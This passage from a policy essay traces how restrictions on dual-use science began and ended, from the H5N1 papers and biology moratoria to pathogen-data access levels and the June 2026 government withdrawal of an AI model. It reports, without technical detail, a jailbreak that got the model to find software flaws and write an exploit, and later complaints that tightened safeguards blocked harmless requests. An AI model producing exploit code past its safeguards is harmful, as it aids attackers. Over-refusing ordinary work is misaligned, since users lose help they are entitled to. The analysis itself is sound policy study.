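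Dutch officials therefore had a power to restrict publication that the American board lacked. They insisted on an export licence despite loud protest, and the first court to hear the case later upheld the requirement. But they used this power only to delay the paper, and granted the licence within three days of the application. This is evidence that a lack of legal authority alone did not decide the outcome. The licence requirement did give the government time to think, but a licensing system can't easily handle every such paper. European virologists estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year on pathogens covered by the export rules.

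### Why the board changed its mind

The Congressional Research Service points out that the board never said how much weight it gave each of its reasons. Some of those reasons came from the default of open publication and would have mattered much less in a field used to restricting access.

The clearest of these is the lack of a way to share the papers only with vetted readers. In December the government had led the board to expect one. By March, the board member Michael Imperiale told NPR, officials were saying that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the papers with some people and not others. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), which carries the interview, describes this as one big reason why publishing everything seemed important the second time.

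When a congressman called the handling of the papers ad hoc and delayed, President Obama's science adviser John Holdren replied that the government "until now has not needed to have a system in place" for restricting such results. Classification was available in theory, but it would have worked poorly because one laboratory was Dutch and many of the people who could use the findings were health officials in Asia and Africa without American security clearances.

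Export law also pushed towards openness, because scientists who agreed to withhold results ended up in more legal trouble than if they had published. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these controls, explained to NPR that the American exemption for fundamental research applies only while scientists share their results freely. Once the two groups reluctantly agreed to hold back the details, the exemption lapsed and they could no longer discuss the work with colleagues abroad. Even the international experts at the board's March meeting needed special licences to read paper copies, which they had to hand back.

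The board's test for withholding also seems to have become stricter. In January its members weighed the two sides and wrote that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefit. In March the board began from strong support for unrestricted communication, with exceptions only where misuse posed a significant, near-term risk or where no benefit could justify the danger. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold. Perhaps the members had always thought this way and only spelled it out later, but either way the presumption in favor of publication comes from scientific custom.

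The board also had reasons that would have applied in any field. The authors had clarified their results, and the majority no longer believed that the papers would immediately help an attacker. Charatsis suspects that the revisions were slight and mostly changed the wording and stressed the benefits, but the board also heard data that weren't in the first manuscripts. It had unpublished findings on how the virus was evolving in the wild, which suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains. It also received a classified security briefing, whose content is unknown.

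Two considerations belong partly to each group. First, countries with H5N1 outbreaks supply virus samples to foreign laboratories, and under a 2011 WHO agreement they can expect a share of the benefits. The board worried that US redaction would damage this cooperation. This is reliance, but more on an agreement about samples than on a habit of publishing papers. Second, redaction would achieve little if an expert could reconstruct the missing methods from earlier publications. Past openness had lowered the marginal risk of the new papers, as it does with AI models.

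### How much precedent explains

Precedent in the strict sense, the demand to treat like cases alike, explains very little of this. The board unanimously backed publication of the 1918 virus in 2005, but six years later it unanimously advised the opposite. Its members saw precedent mainly as a drawback of that advice, and gave it anyway. The main reasons they gave in March for changing course were data, benefits and international cooperation, not consistency with the 2005 decision.

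The lack of a channel for sharing the methods with legitimate laboratories explains far more. In the worked example earlier, a restriction passes more easily if it removes access only from people who don't need it. The December advice met that condition because legitimate laboratories would still have received the methods. Without the channel, the same advice would have kept the methods from flu laboratories around the world, so it would have done much more harm to research, even though the papers were no safer than before.

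This explanation only partly accounts for the votes. All 18 voting members backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper, including the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's, and their stated reason was that Kawaoka had used less virulent strains. The danger of each paper therefore clearly mattered. The six also faced the same all-or-nothing choice as everyone else and still voted to withhold. But if only four of the twelve who supported publishing Fouchier's paper had voted differently, a majority would have opposed it, and it is quite plausible that the missing channel changed that many votes. With such a channel, the members would probably still have reversed their position on Kawaoka's paper, but they might well not have done so on Fouchier's.

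The board urged the government to build a mechanism for controlled access without delay, since it expected more results that only some people should see. But *Nature*'s editors decided that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting readers in future. The government mainly responded by trying to identify risky research earlier. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. NIH reviewed 785 such projects and labelled ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on influenza.

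Earlier review makes sense because many colleagues already know what is in a paper by the time it reaches a journal. The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine worrying papers. The committee has asked authors for changes but, according to Imperiale in 2025, has never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds.

### A toxin sequence that stayed secret

A year after the bird flu papers came out, two scientists in California succeeded in withholding a gene sequence from publication. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the state's public health department, reported a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from an infant with botulism. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the scientists believed that no existing antitoxin worked against this one, which they called type H. After consulting federal agencies, they published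 their findings in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the toxin's gene sequence, which they planned to release once doctors had a treatment.

The secrecy ended when the toxin proved less alarming. Late in 2014 scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the strain and described the toxin as a mosaic of two known types, F and A. In 2015 researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it, which removed the original reason for secrecy.

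This case is some evidence against the view that a default of openness locks a field in. The restriction held for about a year, even though the same journals, laws and career incentives were in place and the government had just backed down over H5N1. Several things made it easier. The researchers wanted the restriction themselves, so nobody had to overrule them. They withheld one item and published the rest, so they still got their paper. The reason was easy for the public to understand (a poison with no antidote), and the restriction could end once an antidote was found. For H5N1, there was no agreed discovery that would have made the methods safe to publish.

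Withholding the sequence also made it harder for other laboratories to check whether type H really was a new type, and later work suggests that the name was a mistake. This one small case can't show that a restriction against the researchers' wishes would have held. But it suggests that a field that publishes by default can still make exceptions when the danger is specific and the people who hold the information agree.

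### Biological AI models and pathogen data

The same argument has now reached AI models trained on biological data. Scientists use them to predict protein structures and design antibodies, and developers often publish them for anyone to download. Some developers have limited a model's abilities by leaving out training data. The start-up EvolutionaryScale excluded millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM3, and the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Both models did worse on tasks involving viruses.

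Leaving out some training data lets a developer release a model openly, without vetting users, and still withhold some abilities. But every user loses those abilities. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale acknowledged that many researchers use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines, and that excluding viral sequences makes the tool less valuable to them. The company would continue to weigh whether to include viral sequences in future models. The same problem arose in 2012: when a restriction can't distinguish a vaccine laboratory from an attacker, its supporters have to justify the loss to both.

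*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes making that distinction by controlling access to the data, which it sorts into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | Data from which a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
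| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits of virus families likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

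At the two highest levels, approved scientists would bring their programs to the data and take away only checked results. Hospitals and health agencies already run systems like this for patient records. An independent board would write the rules. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them, and the government would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. If a similar system had existed for research papers in 2012, the NSABB could probably have kept to its first advice.

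The proposal covers only newly created data. That fits the lesson of H5N1, where controls did little about methods already in the literature, but it also leaves much already public data unrestricted. The scheme assumes that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially useful for giving models dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how fit a virus is from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise that well from limited data.

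A working channel for vetted readers now exists on a small scale. Microsoft researchers and partners including the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience found that AI tools could redesign proteins so that some screening systems for DNA orders failed to recognise them. *Science* published the study in October 2025, and IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the most sensitive material and gives it only to applicants it has checked. Twist's James Diggans told the workshop that reviewers' opinions of an earlier version varied widely, and that the most cautious had outsized influence because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

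Scientists worry most about what access restrictions would do to their careers. Researchers get jobs and grants by publishing, and a dataset or model that others can download earns more citations than one behind an application form. Simone Bianco of Altos Labs told the workshop that limits on access conflict with computer science's culture of openness and may meet resistance. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison credited openness with much of the rapid progress in biological AI, and wanted open science to remain the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Gitter also observed that many developers don't care about journals and post their models online, where no editor can stop them.

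Imperiale, who sat on the NSABB in 2012, questioned whether publication should be the default. Dangerous work has become cheaper and open to many more people, so the balance of risks and benefits that once favoured total openness may have changed. Scientists already accept controlled access to data about human subjects, which is a somewhat encouraging precedent. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe NIH committees that take months to grant access to human genetic data and make decisions that scientists find arbitrary and can hardly appeal. If access to pathogen data involved the same delays, researchers would have good reason to avoid the system.

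Part of the career problem could be fixed. Jennifer Gibson, of the data repository Dryad, suggested letting researchers formally register their risk analyses so that careful work would count on a CV. But withholding data hurts a scientist most when they do it alone while rivals publish. US rules on dual-use research have mostly bound only institutions that take government money, and Bloomfield and colleagues want their proposed rules to cover every scientist, including those in companies. Even then, a laboratory in a country without such rules could publish similar data and take the credit.

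## Moratoria in biology and how they ended

Withholding a paper limits who can repeat an experiment, but several times since 1974, biologists or the governments that fund them have stopped the experiments themselves. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered halt that its supporters usually intend to be temporary. Moratoria are useful for testing the lock-in argument because each has a start date, a stated purpose and, if it is over, somebody who ended it.

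### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. No rule limited who could do this. Laboratories put pieces of frog and fruit-fly DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, and several groups were planning to add DNA from viruses.

Scientists at a conference in 1973 worried that hybrid DNA molecules might be infectious and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. Its committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, replied with a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join its eleven signatories in putting off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other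 would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile work might never happen. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and could have been the first to do the experiments they were putting off.

Nobody could enforce the request, and it made no exemptions. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in science, and everyone observed it even though many scientists protested.

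The letter set no fixed length for the halt but called for an international meeting early the next year. The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. In a show of hands, an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions, which ended the general halt after seven months.

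The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk. The lowest needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, and the highest needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants wanted protection to be strictest at first and expected to raise or lower the levels as they learned more.

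On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that it described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). They bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies chose to comply. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that NIH hurried because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists" and some towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves.

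Fredrickson wrote that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revising. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, could become an epidemic pathogen. But the revision took thirty months. NIH had written no procedure for changing the guidelines, and by then environmental groups, a cabinet secretary and Congress all wanted a say. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and none reached a vote in either house. One lawsuit tried to block a government study of the risk. If it had succeeded, it would have helped preserve the rules by preventing a test of whether they were necessary.

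After the first revision, in December 1978, the rules loosened quickly. In January 1980 NIH lowered the precautions required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain from the guidelines (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague in 1981 that the guidelines become a voluntary code without penalties. NIH's advisory committee rejected that in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that took NIH money and to require advance review of some experiments.

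### The flu researchers' pause, 2012 to 2013

The next halt came on 20 January 2012, when 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments likely to produce highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals. The pause did not cover other flu research. The researchers were responding to the public argument over the two NIH-funded H5N1 papers, which the journals had not yet published, rather than to an accident.

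As in 1974, the researchers could commit only themselves to the pause. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their safety rules. In February the WHO meeting recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed.

By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that the pause had lasted long enough. Dutch advisers had approved the laboratory conditions in Rotterdam, while Canada had decided to require the highest level of containment. The three scientists thought it unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. They did not argue that the modified viruses had turned out to be harmless. Their published studies showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and they said that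 only more experiments would show how great the danger was.

Forty researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) acknowledged that the research carried risk, but argued that the benefits outweighed it because such a virus might emerge in nature anyway. The pause had lasted 369 days, about six times as long as planned. It ended only where governments had decided on conditions for the research, so it continued in the United States and for American-funded work abroad. National approval, with requirements that varied by country, replaced the worldwide pause.

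### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, which in these debates means making a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. It became a government matter in 2014 because two federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu within a few months.

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would provide no new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The government could enforce this halt on research it funded because it controlled the grants, but it could only encourage other researchers, including those with private money, to pause voluntarily. Studies of natural strains could mostly continue, and the head of a funding agency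 could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

U.S. officials planned to spend six months collecting advice on high-risk virus research and three months writing a policy, but they took three years and two months. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the funding pause stopped 21 projects and that the government later funded ten of them through exemptions. When the pause ended, officials still had not decided what to do about a handful of the rest, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

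The pause ended without anyone having to show that the experiments were safe. Under the 2014 announcement, it was to end once the government adopted a policy on this kind of research. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects one at a time, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on that basis.

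Under the framework, senior health officials had to ask whether a project was scientifically sound, whether the pathogen could credibly cause a human pandemic, and whether the potential benefits justified the risks. Applicants also had to show that no safer method was equally effective. NIH's director, Francis Collins, called this "just a way of regularizing the process" and did not consider it a particularly significant change. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch welcomed a formal process as a small step forward but thought a proper review would reject such experiments. The Rutgers biologist Richard Ebright objected that the framework did not require benefits to outweigh risks.

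The last condition would do least to stop the work that most worried critics. Lipsitch pointed out that some questions, such as whether a particular strain could evolve to become highly contagious, can only be answered by dangerous experiments. A scientist asking one of those questions could truthfully say that no safer method existed.

### From review to prohibition, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy to replace the separate rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It covered both dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025.

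On 5 May, the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to suspend projects that might qualify. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Jay Bhattacharya, the new director of NIH, said the public could now refuse the risk of a leak that caused a pandemic. But the deadline passed without a policy, and Reason (2025) reported in September that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research.

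According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Projects that might lead to such an outcome go to a single independent body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. That body is supposed to check that the work will avoid the prohibited outcomes, whereas the 2017 reviewers could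 approve a dangerous experiment if they thought it worthwhile. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy also no longer relies on a list of regulated pathogens and instead looks at what the research could lead to. This makes it broad but vague. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that in practice the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

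The policy also has gaps. Purely computational work, including designing new pathogens with software, stays legal and fundable unless it involves foreign countries or institutions that the government has listed as a concern. The policy does cover making the designed organism in a federally funded laboratory. The government says it would need a new law to stop all privately funded work. It can also speed up review when a public health emergency or national security requires it.

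The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review body. The policy's timetable scheduled the review body for October 2026 and the last of the guidance for January 2027. The suspension will therefore probably last at least twenty months, although its replacement was originally due within 120 days.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror-image bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and predators recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop such a bacterium if it escaped, and it could spread through people, animals and plants.

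In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating them. Nobody has yet made one. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it could become possible in ten to thirty years.

The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that pretty much everyone thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing it is harder than it sounds. Mirror-image molecules are not dangerous in themselves and could make useful medicines, but the better chemists become at building large ones, the closer they get to being able to build a whole cell. Researchers therefore have to decide where to stop. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing for a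 ban or heavy restrictions, while others doubt that a ban makes sense yet.

The American policy of July 2026 lists creating mirror organisms as a prohibited outcome, so federal money cannot fund it. According to Huxiu, no government had banned the research by law as of September 2026.

### What the five cases have in common

| Halt | Trigger | Who could enforce it | Planned length | Actual length | Outside the halt | What replaced it |
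|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Scientists' worries about untested hybrids | Nobody | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months | Other genetic experiments | Containment rules, loosened from 1978 |
| H5N1 transmission, January 2012 | Dispute over two papers | Nobody | 60 days | 369 days, and longer in the US | Other flu research | Approval country by country |
| US gain-of-function funding, October 2014 | Accidents in federal laboratories | Funding agencies | Under a year | 3 years and 2 months | Private money; 10 of 21 projects, by exemption | Case-by-case review |
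| US gain-of-function funding, May 2025 | Presidential order after Covid-19 | Funding agencies | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | Continued under the 2026 policy | Private money | A funding ban, with review of borderline projects |
| Mirror-image bacteria, December 2024 | Warning by 38 scientists | US agencies since July 2026, through funding | Open-ended | Continuing | Mirror-image molecules | Nothing yet |

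These five cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. The middle three belong to one long dispute over the same kind of virus research, in which Fouchier, Kawaoka and Lipsitch all reappear. All five depend heavily on American scientists and funding. They are also well known because a halt actually began. Proposals that nobody took up are much less well documented, yet those are the cases where a permissive past would have had the most effect. The sample can therefore show that a permissive past doesn't always prevent restriction, but not how often it does.

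### Does a permissive past prevent restriction?

Permissive norms didn't prevent later restrictions in these cases. Biologists were free to do recombinant DNA experiments until July 1974, then stopped within weeks, without any precedent for stopping. The H5N1 work is an even clearer example. NIH funded the ferret experiments and the NSABB backed publishing them, but fourteen years later federal policy forbids funding work that makes such a virus more transmissible. It also forbids funding the recreation of extinct pathogens. Huxiu gives the example of the 1918 influenza virus, whose reconstruction the NSABB had also backed publishing.

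The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that people who want to stop something others are used to doing may have to settle for stopping a small part of it. Until 2025, the halts were narrow. The 1974 letter covered two types of experiment, the 2012 pause covered one property of one virus, and the 2014 pause covered 21 projects, almost half of which were allowed to continue. But the risks were narrow too, so a careful committee might have set the same limits even without a history of permissive norms.

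Mirror-image bacteria offer the best comparison, because nobody has ever made one and no laboratory or firm depends on them. In terms of the earlier worked example, a ban would remove access that is worth little, that nobody expects to have, and that has no substitutes. Agreement came unusually easily, but two years after the warning there was still no law against making mirror-image bacteria, so the lack of entrenched users has not been enough to produce legislation.

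None of the five halts was required by a statute forbidding the research. Either scientists stopped voluntarily or the government stopped funding the research. Congress first considered a general law in 1977 but gave up as scientists lobbied against the bills, and the 2026 policy still has to leave private laboratories to future legislation. Withholding government funding, the method that worked best in biology, would hardly affect frontier AI companies, which mostly spend their own and their investors' money.

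### Do restrictions decay into review?

All three of the finished halts gave way to some form of review, which is roughly what the people who started them had asked for. In the 1974 letter, scientists called on NIH to write guidelines. The flu researchers wanted governments to review their rules, and the 2014 announcement made a new policy the condition for resuming. Critics who had hoped for a permanent ban were disappointed, but none of the plans had included one, so the move to review was not a decay of the original restrictions.

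Two of the three finished halts also lasted far longer than planned, as did the wait for a new policy after the 2025 order. Officials found it easier to stop the work than to agree on the terms for restarting it. This does not fit well with the idea that restrictions collapse quickly, and all of these halts lasted longer than the 18-day suspension of the AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The clearest weakening came after the halts, when NIH kept relaxing the recombinant DNA guidelines until most experiments were exempt.

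Restrictions that have loosened can also tighten again. The United States paused funding in 2014, moved to case-by-case review in 2017, and then banned funding outright in 2025 and 2026. Someone looking at the record in 2018 could have wrongly concluded that restrictions on biology always loosen.

It matters whether a restriction softened because people learned that the work was safer than they had feared, or because those who wanted to do it pressured the others into giving in. The rules on recombinant DNA softened mostly for the first reason. Johnson wrote in 1982 that, after ten years of experience, many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. Infection experts could have told the Asilomar organisers in 1975 some of what later changed people's minds. Pressure also played a part. Scientists lobbied hard against legislation, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court allowed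 patents on engineered organisms, which gave companies more reason to care about the rules. But the committee's vote in 1982 to keep the rules mandatory suggests that it was weighing the evidence and not just giving in to pressure.

The flu pause of 2012 ended without comparable evidence. The researchers who had stopped their work decided that the pause had met its aims, and they had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The funding pause ended because officials had finished writing a procedure. Neither ending shows bad faith, and the new procedures added some protection, but nobody had shown that a laboratory-made pandemic virus was less dangerous than it had seemed. The tightening of 2025 also came before the evidence was settled. The Covid-19 pandemic had made people much more worried about laboratory leaks, although scientists still disagreed about whether a laboratory was involved.

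The difference may come from the research itself. After Asilomar, biologists could run low-risk experiments first, see that the weakened bacteria did not spread, and relax the rules a step at a time. Experiments that make a flu virus more contagious have no similar low-risk starting point. Years without an accident are only weak evidence of safety when one accident could cause a pandemic, and a complete halt produces no evidence about safety.

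## Withdrawing or delaying a model: the June 2026 cases

Withdrawing an AI model takes away something its customers use, which hardly ever happened to people outside the laboratory when biologists halted an experiment. A withdrawal should therefore show fairly directly whether users' reliance on a model can defeat a restriction. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6.

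### Fable 5 from release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Relations between the company and the Trump administration were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Officials had also recently asked it to cut off a foreign telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China, and it had done so.

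Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy called Bessent the same day and also raised concerns about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

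By Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called back after realising that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

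Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. They worked with the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Both agencies judged the company's first changes inadequate. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. He kept Fable 5 under the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

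Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with tighter safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes some users complaining within days about blocked questions on basic biology and more restricted coding help. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe, who had already seen the model balk at innocuous questions about drug patents, found it even more restrictive.

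Anthropic accepted conditions too. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks itself, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for the tests.

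### The government's case and Anthropic's

Lutnick's order cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also complained about the company's conduct. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated finding.

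Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company denied that one narrow jailbreak was grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It thought that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It also pointed out that other companies' models could already find the same software flaws.

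In the same statement, Anthropic conceded that it suspected no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It expected somebody eventually to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Amazon's method was much narrower. It got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it used a transparent process set out in law. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much evidence a recall needs and who should weigh it, and neither maintained that a model already on sale must stay on sale.

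The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, thought Anthropic had less to complain about. Its *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that the company itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, the public version posed a foreseeable risk, large enough that a government might intervene if another technology posed it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a harsher view from the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

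The Center's argument depends on whether the safeguards were easy to bypass, and the public evidence suggests they weren't. Outside testers and Anthropic staff had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had got the answers by asking what an ordinary defender would ask. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Still, CAISI was one of the two agencies that had rejected the first fixes, so its staff presumably thought there was something to repair. Officials said the government had run its own tests, but Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

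Even whether the government had approved the release is disputed. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit approval. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that officials had heard about the launch date several times and hadn't objected. Without a formal procedure, the company could interpret officials' silence as consent when the officials didn't mean it that way.

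Anthropic's objection is weakest where it appeals to users' reliance on the model. The hundreds of millions of people mentioned in its statement had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, which is hardly long enough to rebuild a business around a model, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout. Most users lost a better tool that they had just been given and expected to keep. That loss is real, but smaller than it would have been if the government had switched off a model that firms had used for a year.

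### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began briefing the administration on GPT-5.6 before the Fable 5 order. In late June the White House offices for cyber security and science policy asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that they did so because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

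The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI didn't publish their names or accept applications to join. Over the next two weeks, CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after talking to the government, but doesn't list them.

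OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement on the first day, arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. But it went along with the request because it saw this as the surest route to a wide release within weeks. Altman had told staff in a memo that the public version might come a "couple of weeks later", and it came after 13 days. The delay lasted about as long as the company had expected before anyone outside could object, so there is little reason to think protest shortened it.

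Formally, the government never restricted GPT-5.6. A White House official objected to the term "green light" in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official relied on the 2 June executive order, which made government testing voluntary. But ten days after that order, the Commerce Department had shown that it could act against a company that declined a request.

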